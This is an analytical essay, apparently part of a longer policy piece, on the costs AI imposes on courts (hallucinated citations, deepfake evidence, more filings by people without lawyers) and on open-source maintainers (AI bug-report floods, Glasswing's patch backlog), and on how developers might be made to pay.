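Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on material AI had invented. It contained 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). About two thirds come from the United States (1,492 of 2,184 in October; Vaquill AI, 2026), partly because American court records are easier to search. Most of the people in the database represented themselves, but more than 800 cases involved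 licensed lawyers, according to Hicks's *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (2026). A separate British count, Matthew Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), includes suspected cases as well as confirmed ones.

Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, is not meant to cover every fake citation. It misses those nobody noticed and those a lawyer withdrew before a judge had to mention them.

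The number of cases seems to be falling. Charlotin counted 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the first half or so of the fourth. The latest figures will rise as he finds more decisions. The database grew by 150 cases between 10 October and 23 November, more than the fourth-quarter total, so some of the additions must have been from earlier quarters. Charlotin credits better models and tools for the decline, and told Robert that there aren't that many cases, all things considered. This view is more credible because he has built a citation checker, which gives him some interest in the problem looking large.

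A single case can still take up a lot of time. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 case that made the problem famous, two New York lawyers cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When the judge questioned them, they submitted copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. Another New York judge, Linda Kevins, has pointed out that such errors also waste the other side's money and can harm the reputation of judges whose names appear on the fake opinions (AFP, *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs*, 2026).

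An AI detector is a poor way to find these citations. Researchers at Stanford found that one detector flagged from 10% to 98% of the same court complaints, depending on its settings. Legal writing has a narrow vocabulary and many standard phrases, which give a detector fewer signals. The researchers then calibrated their method on filings known to contain invented cases and found signs of AI drafting in more than a third of the 2026 complaints they examined from Santa Clara County (Stanford HAI, *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses*). The share was similar in San Francisco, and both figures exclude debt collection cases (KQED, *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers*).

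Suppose a court receives 1,000 complaints. AI helped draft 350 of them, and five of those cite an invented case. A perfect detector of AI use would flag all 350, but a clerk would still have to look up the citations in each one to find the five.

### How an automated citation check works

One of the fake cases in *Mata* was "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines, 925 F.3d 1339". The number refers to page 1339 of volume 925 of the Federal Reporter, a series that prints decisions of US appeals courts. Software can check such a citation in a few steps:

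1. It searches the brief for text in the form of a citation.
2. It looks up each citation in a database of real cases. Here it would find no case that starts on page 1339, because that page is in the middle of a different decision.
3. If it finds a case, it compares the name, court and year with those in the brief. This catches an invented name attached to a real page number.
4. If the brief quotes the case, it can search the decision for the quoted words.
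5. It lists whatever it couldn't match, and a person looks into those items.

Free Law Project, an American non-profit, has offered software developers a free citation-lookup service since 2024. It checks citations against more than 18 million in CourtListener, the organisation's public database.

Suppose a clerk checks a brief that cites 30 cases. At two minutes per case, the work takes an hour, which costs $30 at $30 an hour. If software does the lookups for a few cents and leaves two unmatched citations that take the clerk five minutes each, the cost falls to about $5. American federal district courts receive about 300,000 new civil suits a year, according to the ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets*. If each suit produced four such briefs, checking them all would cost $36 million by hand or about $6 million with software. These totals estimate the cost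 of catching all the invented cases, not current spending, because courts don't look up every citation today.

The court could save most of the $6 million by running the check when somebody uploads a brief. The filer would see the unmatched citations and could correct them before a clerk or judge spent time on them. This would especially help people without lawyers, who may not know that chatbots invent cases.

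Failing to find a citation in a database is weak evidence that the case is fake unless the database is nearly complete. If the database holds 98% of real cases, a brief with 30 genuine citations will produce 0.6 false alarms on average, compared with 0.06 if it holds 99.8%. Free Law Project can collect federal records from one central system, but most American cases are in state courts, whose records are scattered. It has state courts' opinions and will soon add case files from five states. Money for open case law could therefore improve citation checking more than additional software would.

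The software also can't check whether a real case supports the argument. Reading each of the 30 cases for 15 minutes would take the clerk seven and a half hours and cost $225. Judges and clerks read important cases before AI too, so only part of this is an extra burden, but that part grows if AI misdescribes cases more often than lawyers did. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who learned that the quotations in his filing didn't exist. He removed the quotation marks but left the wrong account of the cases in place, and the court ordered him to pay $2,500.

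A case may also no longer be good law because a higher court has overturned it. Commercial services called citators track this, but they require a paid subscription. Free Law Project is building a free one and testing it with more than 80 volunteer legal experts.

### More filings from people without lawyers

For about two decades, people without lawyers brought or defended roughly 11% of American federal civil cases, excluding prisoners' cases. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) found that the share reached 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year. The number of such cases rose from an average of 23,210 a year to 41,490, almost entirely because more people sued without a lawyer.

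Each case also generates more work. The docket, the court's list of everything filed or ordered in a case, used to gain 16.9 entries in the first 180 days of a self-represented case, but by the second quarter of 2025 it gained 23.3. With more cases and more entries in each, total entries per court were 158% above their earlier average, although cases took no longer to finish. Opposing parties have to respond as well. A law firm that represents employers found that employment suits by people without lawyers rose 49% in 2025 (Strom, 2026, *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs*).

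People disagree about how much of this rise AI caused. Shah and Levy don't claim to have proved that AI caused any of it, but the rise is concentrated in cases where writing a complaint is much of the work, and it appears in nearly every state. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* replies that these are also the cases poorer people bring, and that household debt was rising at the same time. It adds that federal agencies cut back enforcement in 2025, which left more people to sue for themselves. An official at the National Center for State Courts told MLex (*AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*) that the studies don't rule out that people would have filed without AI.

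Cohen-Sasson's *The New Pro Se* (2026) suggests that AI-written text explains only part of the increase in suits filed by people without lawyers. After ChatGPT's release, they filed 2,271 more suits per quarter on average, which is 35% of the new total. But only 13.9% of the complaints that Cohen-Sasson examined, excluding those on standard court forms, showed extra signs of AI drafting. The two numbers cover somewhat different cases, and the second would miss people who asked a chatbot for advice but wrote the complaint themselves. Still, a legislature that charged developers for the entire increase would probably charge them too much.

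Georgetown Law also thinks it unfair to call these litigants a burden when AI may be the only legal help they can afford. Courts have to hear their claims, and a good claim that somebody could bring only with a chatbot's help is a benefit of AI. That benefit looks modest so far. Cohen-Sasson found that courts dismissed 61.1% of the complaints with strong signs of AI drafting and 53.6% of the others, and that the AI-drafted ones were no more likely to win. But nearly four in ten of the AI-drafted complaints were not dismissed, so a filter that rejected all AI-drafted complaints would block many claims that deserved a hearing.

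Filing fees cover little of the added work. At $405 each, the 18,280 additional cases would bring in at most $7.4 million a year, before waivers for people who can't afford the fee, and the fee doesn't rise with the number of motions. A fund could pay for more clerks and for staff who explain the procedure to litigants, but not for more federal judges, because only Congress can create those posts. Some judges are trying to limit the volume instead. Mach's *Courts 'cannot provide an unlimited audience' to AI filings* (2026) reports that an appeal judge in British Columbia has warned litigants that the court's time is limited.

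The federal courts publish standard complaint forms. Developers could design chatbots to start with the right form when asked to draft a complaint, and to warn the user if the claim belongs in another court. This might reduce the time a clerk spends on each complaint, though it could also encourage more people to file.

### Recordings that may be fake

So far there has been more concern about fabricated evidence than actual cases of it. As of November 2025, the law professor who drafts evidence rules for the US federal courts had found no reported decision about a deepfake offered as evidence, according to testimony published by U.S. Courts (2026). But two months earlier, a California trial judge had thrown out a housing case, *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, after noticing that a witness in a video had a flat voice and kept repeating the same expressions.

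Other fakes may have passed unnoticed. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a person in Texas who was indicted based on audiovisual material that an informant had fabricated. Prosecutors later dropped the case. Nobody has established whether the informant used AI to make the material, and rulemakers learned of the case only because a judge mentioned it in a survey.

A deepfake can pass as genuine, and people can also dismiss a genuine recording as a deepfake. The lawyer Kyla Lee explains in *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (2026) that the Council's guidance warns judges about both risks. In one Ontario case, the court accepted that deepfakes were improving but rejected an unsupported claim that somebody had manipulated police body-camera footage.

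Suppose a landlord offers an audio file in which a tenant threatens him, and the tenant says it is fake. The developers' free checkers and the file's signed metadata could help, within limits:

| Result | What it shows | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| A checker finds a developer's watermark | That developer's AI probably made or altered the file | Whether AI invented the threat or only removed background noise |
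| A checker finds nothing | Very little | Whether another company's model made it, or somebody removed the mark |
| The file has a valid signature from a recording device | Nobody has changed the file since the device signed it | Whether the device recorded the tenant or a loudspeaker |
| The file has no signature | Very little | Whether the phone never added one or a messaging app removed it |

A watermark would therefore help the tenant a great deal, but its absence would hardly help the landlord. California banned the deletion of digital watermarks in September 2026, according to the Governor of California's *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026), but a dishonest landlord might ignore the ban or use a model that adds no watermark. Judges should not treat an unsigned recording as suspicious, since that would favour people with newer phones.

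### The proposed evidence rules

American rulemakers have drafted two rules on AI evidence, but neither is in force. One of them, Rule 707, covers evidence that a party acknowledges is machine-generated, such as a program's estimate of a car's speed. If no expert testifies about it, the evidence would have to meet the same standard as expert testimony, according to the draft quoted by Bexis (2025). The party offering it would have to show that it rests on sufficient data and a reliable method.

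The public could comment on proposed Rule 707 from August 2025 to February 2026. Proskauer reports that the American Association for Justice, a lawyers' group, thought the rule too broad. In May, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2026) recommended no action for the time being. The committee revised the draft and planned to study it further, along with the problem of deepfakes.

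Draft Rule 901(c) covers evidence that may be fabricated. Now, somebody who offers a recording only has to produce enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find it genuine. Under the draft, as Mondaq explains it, the tenant would have to make a threshold showing that AI had fabricated the file. The landlord would then have to persuade the judge that it was more likely genuine than not. The committee has kept this draft in reserve so that it can act quickly if deepfakes become a problem, according to UIC Law Library's *A Deepfake Evidentiary Rule (Just in Case)*. It scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether either rule is necessary (LCJ, *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*). That month OpenAI and Meta warned that deepfakes could cause difficulties for courts, IBTimes UK reported in *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026). Ontario is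 preparing its own rules on AI-generated evidence and deepfakes for civil cases (Wilbur, *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*, 2026).

Rule 901(c) would make free checkers more valuable. If a forensic examiner charges $300 an hour and needs ten hours, the tenant would have to spend $3,000 just to raise the issue. A positive result from a developer's free checker might be enough to raise it.

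But the checker's result is itself machine-generated evidence. If Rule 707 or a similar rule took effect, the tenant would probably have to show that the checker was reliable, which is hard when companies don't publish their checkers' error rates. A duty to supply a checker would be more useful to courts if it also required the developer to publish those rates and provide a sworn statement of how the tool works.

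### Who should pay for checking

Lawyers are the obvious choice to bear the cost of checking their own citations. They already have a duty to check them, they can charge the client, and a check costs a few dollars, far less than the fee for writing a brief. Courts can also punish them if they don't. In March 2026, a federal court ordered a lawyer in Oregon to pay $109,700 in sanctions and costs, according to OPB's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026). Some lawmakers have tightened the duty. One state's court rules now require filers to verify that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited" (UNC Law Library, *Handling Hallucinations*, 2026), and California forbids lawyers to delegate core work, such as drafting briefs, entirely to AI.

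It is less clear how well punishment works. In April, Charlotin said penalties and cases were both still increasing. When cases later fell, he mainly credited better AI. Penalties may have contributed after a delay, but his explanation suggests that developers can prevent more invented citations than judges can.

Punishment works worst against people without lawyers, who appear in most of the cases. Someone who sued over an unpaid wage can't pay $109,700. The court can dismiss the claim, but the clerk has already spent time on it, and it may have been a good claim. The argument for making developers pay is therefore strongest in these cases, since the person who made the mistake often can't cover its cost and may have used a chatbot because a lawyer was too expensive.

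Even a lawyer may rely on an AI answer without having chosen to use a chatbot. In Britain, a senior crown prosecutor cited an invented case in the High Court. *The Guardian* understood that the case came from an AI answer generated during an internet search, according to the report quoted in *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026). The prosecutor should have looked the case up, but the search company could also have checked that it existed before displaying it.

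Developers can reduce such errors by connecting their products to real case law. Hicks explains that users can already link several popular AI assistants to the CourtListener database, so that the assistant looks cases up instead of guessing. But the people who most need this are the least likely to know about it, so a developer could turn the connection on by default for legal questions and have the assistant label any case it couldn't find. The developer should then help fund the database, because otherwise a non-profit that asks the public for donations would have to pay for millions of lookups.

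Connecting a legal research tool to case law doesn't prevent every error. A 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues, cited by UNC Law Library, found that such tools still hallucinated in 17% to 33% of answers. Those tools are now old, but in more recent tests described by Hicks, even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that courts had set aside or conceded points that the client didn't need to give up. Looking up cases can't catch an unnecessary concession, and a person without a lawyer may not notice it.

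Only the developer, which holds the watermark key, can say with much confidence whether its system made a file. Requiring developers to answer this question for courts would cost little now, because few disputes over deepfakes reach a judgment.

### Courts' independence from AI companies

AI companies are sued, for example over copyright, so a court that relied on their tools might be relying on a party to one of its cases. Suppose someone claimed that a company's voice generator had produced a defamatory recording, and only the company's own tool could confirm it. A negative result would look suspicious even if it were accurate. A company that ran a court's citation checker might also see which cases a judge looked up before a ruling and infer how the judge was leaning.

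Many courts already depend to some extent on private suppliers such as Westlaw and LexisNexis, whose owners are also litigants. But those courts choose and pay for their supplier, and they can switch to the competitor. A free tool from a defendant is closer to a gift, and it would be harder to replace if the court had no budget for an alternative.

Courts can avoid this problem fairly easily when they check citations. A court can run open-source software on its own computers with a public database, so that no developer sees the searches. It can test the software by submitting briefs that contain known fake citations, and either side can challenge a result by looking up the cited case. Developers could pay for all of this without supplying it if a public body collected the money and set each company's share in advance. A company that lost a case then couldn't cut its contribution in response.

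Provenance checks are harder to separate from the developer because the developer holds the key needed to run them. The litigants could run the checks themselves and question each other's results, as they do with expert witnesses, which would at least keep the developer from dealing directly with the judge. When the developer is a party to the case, an outside laboratory should run the check, using a key and detector that the developer deposited before the dispute began.

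## Help for security teams and software maintainers

Software maintainers look after a program's code, and unpaid volunteers do this for much of the free software that companies and governments rely on. After a maintainer confirms that a reported flaw is real, somebody still has to write a fix, test it and get it onto other people's computers. A judge who finds that a cited case doesn't exist has less left to do, because the judge can strike the citation and move on.

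AI has added to this work in three ways. People send maintainers worthless chatbot-written reports. AI systems find genuine flaws faster than maintainers can fix them. Attackers use AI to break into computers more cheaply, which adds work for the security teams of the organisations they attack.

### Worthless reports

In April 2019 the curl project began paying people who reported security flaws. Rewards attract skilled researchers, but also people who ask a chatbot for a flaw and submit whatever it writes. In *Don't Insert Crazy! On cURL and AI Slop*, Stenberg describes long, elaborate reports with made-up function names, which maintainers have to disprove by hand. Fewer than one report in twenty described a real flaw. Stenberg had earlier estimated that each report takes one and a half to twelve working hours, so curl's team would spend at least 30 hours, and perhaps 240, for every real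 flaw.

Stenberg first tried to make reporters do their own research. According to the Linux news site LWN, he added a form that asked whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. He banned people, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped a little. Finally, he ended the payments on 31 January 2026, as he announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026).

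A detector of AI text wouldn't have saved curl's bug bounty programme, because it would have flagged useful reports too. According to *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, over a hundred reports that people prepared with AI's help have led to fixes in curl. A mistaken report wastes as much of maintainers' time when it comes from a human expert as when it comes from a chatbot, so they need to know whether they can reproduce the flaw.

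Developers could have a chatbot try to reproduce a flaw before writing it up, and tell the user if it can't. That would stop some reports from people who believe what the chatbot told them. It would do less to stop people who only want the reward, and ending the payments was probably the better remedy for them.

### Real flaws that nobody has time to fix

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws. Anthropic also ran the model on more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read. By late May the model had found 23,019 possible flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Outside security firms, and occasionally Anthropic, checked 1,752 of those the model rated as serious and found that 90.6% were real.

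Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write patches. A serious flaw took two weeks on average to patch. A project fixing such flaws one at a time could finish six in the 90 days that researchers customarily wait before publishing a flaw.

A mailing-list post archived by Openwall (2026) preserves Anthropic's figures from May, and KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), an article on a German AI site, gives those from November:

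| Flaws Anthropic found in open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws that maintainers had patched rose from 6% to 12%, but the number still unpatched tripled. Some of these are duplicates or flaws that the maintainers don't intend to fix, so the true backlog is smaller.

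VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a lower figure for patches, 217, which Poireault (2026) also reported in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. KIberblick explains that 217 is the number marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, while 629 includes fixes by maintainers who never replied to the report. The higher figure is more plausible, since VulnCheck has tracked 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic. Neither source is disinterested, since VulnCheck sells data on software flaws and KIberblick runs a small AI scanning service.

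Anthropic's accuracy figure, now 94.2%, covers only the 6,376 findings that outside firms have checked, about a sixth of the total, and counts duplicates as valid. The reports that maintainers receive can be much less accurate. In October Anthropic opened a scanning service for open-source projects, and sent nearly 5,000 of its reports unchecked to projects that had agreed to this. By VulnCheck's count, curl had rejected 19 of 34 published reports, confirmed six as low-severity flaws and not yet assessed the other nine. Curl is only one project, but its maintainers still had to investigate the 19 reports they rejected.

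Claude's severity ratings don't help maintainers much in deciding what to fix first. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) looked at findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%.

More checking before a report goes out seems to lead to more fixes. KIberblick's service reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, each with evidence that the maintainers could reproduce, and 80% of the flaws now have a fix. These figures are KIberblick's own, and its projects may have been easier ones, but the gap between 80% and 12% is large.

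Volunteers have begun to ration their time. The OpenJS Foundation, which supports JavaScript projects, stopped handling security reports from 17 September to 6 October, after curl took a summer break. Even so, the foundation published 34 flaws in September, its highest monthly total so far, all in the first 16 days, according to *Newsletter #017* (Gascón, 2026). Since 26 October, curl has required reports of low- and medium-severity flaws to be made publicly. This spares the team the work of handling them confidentially, but it also lets attackers read them.

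### Attacks that cost less

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said on 24 November that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency attributes the rise to attackers combining widely available hacking software with cheap open models or with access bought from illegal resellers, and none of the weaknesses they exploit are new.

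Three weeks earlier, British officials had said that experts had not yet seen a rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly discovered flaws. The Linux kernel project alone had patched more than a thousand flaws in October, according to Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026). The two statements are compatible if attackers mainly use AI to exploit familiar weaknesses faster. VulnCheck similarly found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 flaws that Anthropic was credited with finding.

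A free scan for unknown flaws is of little use to a hospital that hasn't installed last year's updates. The hospital needs staff to install them, turn on two-step logins and read the logs. It is usually also the cheapest cost avoider for these weaknesses, since nobody else can update its computers. But it may not have the money, and an AI developer could hardly have foreseen which hospital would need funding.

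### From discovery to installed patch

PHP is a programming language that runs about 70% of the websites whose server language is known. On 21 October 2026, the PHP project released emergency fixes for two flaws that could let a stranger run code on a website's server. The events before and after the release show where different kinds of help can be useful.

**Discovery.** Audit money and access to models help with discovery. OpenSSF's *The PHP Security Wake-Up Call* (2026) reports that Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency paid for a security audit in 2024, and that follow-up work found hints of the problem behind one of the two flaws. In August 2026 the security firm Calif found the first flaw with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, during an audit that OpenAI funded. Constantin's *PHP2Shell* (2026) reports that Google's security company Wiz independently found both flaws some weeks later, using models from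 Google and OpenAI.

**Triage.** PHP's security team is a small group of volunteers and paid contractors. *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) explains that someone reads every report and tries to reproduce the flaw before the team reaches a verdict. Outside engineers can take over part of this work by confirming flaws before reporting them.

The PHP Foundation told EconoTimes that a shortage of specialists and a habit of deciding by consensus had slowed work on one flaw for months (*PHP Moves Security Fixes Forward After Vulnerability IDs Leak*, 2026). A safe fix also had to keep existing websites and third-party extensions working. An AI model can draft and test a patch, but an experienced maintainer has to decide which side effects are acceptable, so paying maintainers' salaries helps most with repairing flaws.

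The companies involved tried to keep the flaws secret until the patches were ready, and Krazit judged in *How the security community found the PHP flaws* (2026) that they almost succeeded. Word leaked a day before the planned disclosure, according to Poireault's *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* (2026), and PHP brought the release forward. British and EU cyber agencies advised organisations to take systems offline in the meantime.

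*PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (InfoQ, 2026) reports that Amazon recorded an attempted attack four days before the patches, so somebody else knew of the flaw before the public did. This casts doubt on OpenAI's account of the episode as AI finding a dangerous flaw before criminals did. The computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy argues that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working attack, which makes secrecy less effective and fast patching more important (InfoQ, *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure*, 2026).

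**Installation.** A published fix protects a server only once it is installed. *PHP's Emergency Fixes Highlight Reliance on Limited Security Staff* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes how a volunteer, Ondřej Surý, prepared installable packages of the PHP fixes. Website operators then spent the day working out whether they used PHP, where to get the update and how to tell that it had worked. Software vendors and hosting companies can do more at this stage than AI developers, though an AI developer could supply a simple tool that looks for outdated versions.

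PHP patched seven more critical flaws on 19 November, and one of the patches completed an October fix (Arghire, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*, 2026). That morning, the project was still preparing a fix for a flaw that had become public two days after the October release (Arghire, *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*, 2026).

OpenAI's money and models helped mainly with discovery, while much of the delay came later.

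### What developers have given

Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits to Project Glasswing. It also donated $4 million: $2.5 million to Alpha-Omega and the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), two security bodies at the Linux Foundation, and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation (Linux Foundation, *Introducing Project Glasswing*). In August it added a $35 million fund for open-source security, also in credits (Anthropic, *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). Before Glasswing, it had promised the Python Software Foundation $1.5 million over two years (Willison, 2026).

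OpenAI has committed $1 billion in subsidised access to its security programme, Daybreak. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes the part meant for open-source projects. Engineers from the security firm Trail of Bits reproduce each finding, remove duplicates and correct the severity rating before a maintainer sees it. They also write and test patches, and the maintainers decide what to accept. By June the engineers had worked on 19 projects, found hundreds of security issues and got dozens of patches accepted.

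In October 2025, Google DeepMind introduced CodeMender, an AI agent that writes security patches. By then it had contributed 72 fixes to open-source projects, each reviewed by a researcher.

Google and other AI and cloud companies also gave a total of $12.5 million to open-source security in March 2026. The Linux Foundation (2026) lists Anthropic, AWS, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI as the donors. Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF manage the money.

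| Programme | In kind | Cash |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Glasswing | Early model access; up to $100 million in credits | $4 million |
| Anthropic: Defender Advantage Fund | $35 million in credits | None announced |
| Anthropic: Python Software Foundation | None announced | $1.5 million over two years |
| OpenAI: Daybreak | $1 billion in subsidised access; engineers' time for selected projects | None announced |
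| Joint fund of AI and cloud companies | Tools and training | $12.5 million |

The cash column may include some money twice. AWS contributed $2.5 million to the joint fund, a fifth of the total. Anthropic's Glasswing donation to the same two bodies was also $2.5 million, so it may be Anthropic's share of the fund.

Anthropic's credits add up to $135 million, compared with $5.5 million in cash. Even if its share of the joint fund is added to that cash, it has promised about $17 in credits for every dollar in cash. Credits also cost the developer less than their face value, because running a model costs less than customers pay for it, and some credits may go unused.

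A project can spend credits on sorting reports, finding duplicates and drafting patches. But Surý can't pay rent with them, and PHP could not have used them to hire a specialist. Cash from the joint fund made that hire possible. A grant from Alpha-Omega pays for a security team at the PHP Foundation. In September that team hired Daniel Scherzer on a short-term basis to work through reported problems that aren't security flaws but are still worth fixing (Barron, 2026, *Welcoming Daniel Scherzer to the Ecosystem Security Team*). Fixing these problems also prevents repeat reports of them.

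If a fix takes 20 hours of skilled work at $100 an hour, it costs $2,000. At that rate, fixing the 4,458 reported flaws that are still open would cost about $8.9 million, which is most of the joint fund. Anthropic has roughly 32,900 more findings that it hasn't reported. If four fifths of those also need a fix, they would cost another $53 million. The total of about $62 million is five times the joint fund, and it covers the flaws that one company found in about seven months.

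That is still less than half the face value of Anthropic's credits. The companies have therefore promised enough in total, but mostly as credits, which can't pay a maintainer. If AI-drafted patches halved the working time, the bill would fall to about $31 million, so the best use of the credits may be to reduce the work that has to be paid for in cash.

Engineers' time is a good compromise between credits and cash. According to Trail of Bits, projects selected for Patch the Planet get a week of dedicated engineering, including patches. Providing a week for each of the 680 projects to which Anthropic has reported flaws would take about 14 engineers working for a year. At $250,000 each, that would cost $3.5 million. But these projects have received seven or eight reports on average, so one week would often not be enough.

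### A head start for defenders

Glasswing's most unusual contribution is the time it gives defenders. A developer that discovers its new model is good at finding flaws can let them use it before anyone else. Anthropic began with eleven outside launch partners and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. In June it invited about 150 more (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

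In the first month or so, the partners found more than ten thousand serious flaws in their software. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Over roughly the same period, open-source maintainers patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic reported to them. Some of the difference arose because many of those reports were only weeks old. But Mozilla could also assign employees to the work, and a head start helps an organisation much more when it has people to use it.

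Giving more defenders early access also creates more chances for the model to reach an attacker. Anthropic's partial solution, available to business customers since August, is a tool that uses Claude Mythos 5 to scan a customer's own code and list flaws with suggested patches. Customers can't give the model other instructions through the tool. A volunteer project could benefit from the same arrangement without having to protect the model itself.

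Early access wouldn't have made much difference to PHP. Calif said it had used only generally available models and no special tools, and that its knowledge of PHP's history mattered more than the model. Anyone with a subscription and enough expertise could have found the flaw. OpenAI contributed a reason for experts to look at PHP and money to pay them.

The security expert Bruce Schneier complained in June that almost none of the Glasswing flaws had a patch and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it instead of releasing details (Schneier, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, 2026). Anthropic has good reason to withhold details of unpatched flaws, since attackers could use them. That reason doesn't apply to the totals, which should at least agree, but in September Garrity found 421 patched flaws on Anthropic's dashboard and 202 in its ledger.

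### The case for making help compulsory

Early access is well suited to a legal duty because only the developer can provide it. A government can fund maintainers at any time, but once a model is released, it can't give them the weeks they could have had to prepare. The present programmes are also voluntary, and the companies choose who benefits. OpenAI, for example, has offered maintainers six months of free ChatGPT Pro (The Decoder), after which they presumably have to pay or lose access.

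The best argument against compulsion is that the same models also help defenders a great deal. In three weeks, Anthropic's business customers patched over 2,100 flaws in their own code with Claude Opus 4.7, which was already on general sale. A law that delayed every release would delay this work too, and organisations outside the early-access programme would wait longest. Requiring developers to give maintainers scan results some weeks before release would avoid most of that delay if the developers did the scanning during their own safety tests.

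A duty on the leading developers would also miss many attackers. The NCSC blames cheap open models for part of the recent rise, and it would be hard to justify making Anthropic or OpenAI pay for attacks that use somebody else's model. But if the illegal resellers are selling access to a developer's own service, that developer can look for suspicious accounts and close them, much as a phone company can drop a customer who makes scam calls.

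Yoon argues in *On AI Funding and Open Source Sustainability* that credits tie security research to the donor's platform and steer it towards topics that suit the donor. The concern is reasonable, because a project that builds its checking around Claude would have to start paying or rebuild its system when the credits ran out. For now, projects can accept help from several companies, as curl has done by joining Patch the Planet while also receiving reports from Anthropic. A law that counted credits towards a company's obligation would make the problem worse, because it would reward developers for signing up future customers.

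The case for making a developer fund help is strongest when the developer sends the security reports itself. When Anthropic scans a project and reports 30 flaws to its maintainer, no user is involved, just as none is involved when a company's crawler overloads a library website. Anthropic decides how many reports to send and how carefully to check them. In an April discussion among maintainers, one participant asked people who publish AI-found flaws to include a possible patch, and not to "just drop work on a random person". Stanley, who coordinates security reports for large projects, agreed in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026).

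A rule could require any developer that reports flaws in bulk to reproduce each one, offer a tested patch and slow down when a project asks. Patch the Planet already comes close to this. Anthropic normally has its findings checked and sends unchecked reports only to projects that want them.

Developers might respond to the rule by reporting fewer flaws, which would leave more for attackers to find. Projects should therefore be free to waive the checks, and the rule would need a deadline for reporting serious flaws. In May, Anthropic already had 827 confirmed serious flaws waiting to be reported, and Garrity later counted 18 findings that somebody else had patched before Anthropic told the maintainers. Those 18 caused no harm, but an attacker could have found them first.

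## How a duty could be scoped and paid for

A rule about bulk security reports can be short, because the developer sends the reports itself and knows who has to deal with them. A broader duty requires deciding which burdens count, which companies are responsible, what they owe, and who controls any money they pay.

### Which burdens should count

A law could require a burden to pass four tests before developers owed anything for it:

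1. It comes from AI systems, whether one developer's or the whole industry's.
2. It takes up a substantial share of the burdened party's time or money.
3. Some countermeasure reduces it in practice.
4. That countermeasure doesn't do more harm than the burden does.

The false tip to the Philadelphia police clearly came from an AI system, but it took up too little of their time to count.

The size of a burden should be measured relative to the burdened party's resources. An office of 50 people who each work 1,600 hours a year has 80,000 hours, so 2,000 hours of extra checking take up 2.5% of its time. Three volunteers who each give a software project 200 hours a year have 600 hours in total, so 60 hours spent on worthless reports take up 10% of their time. A threshold of 1,000 hours would help the office and exclude the volunteers, who lose a larger share of their time.

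Photographs sent to newsrooms are an easy case for such a duty if checking them takes up much of a picture desk's time. A watermark can show whose system made a picture, and it usually survives ordinary handling. Nemecek and colleagues altered ten watermarked images and videos by compressing them, speeding them up or adding noise, and could still detect the mark in 19 of the 20 altered versions. The sample was tiny and nobody was trying hard to remove the marks, but the result suggests that a free detector would work. The detector would also do little harm, because an editor can ask for the original file before rejecting a picture it flags.

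Student essays are a harder case. Developers as a group cause the extra work, and 40 hours of investigations is a lot for one lecturer. But a detector would miss many students who reworded their essays, and a false accusation could seriously harm an honest student. A short oral examination avoids both problems.

So the tests have to apply to a burden together with a particular countermeasure. The burden that AI-written essays place on schools fails the tests if the countermeasure is a detector, but probably passes if it is staff time. In that case, developers would owe schools money rather than software.

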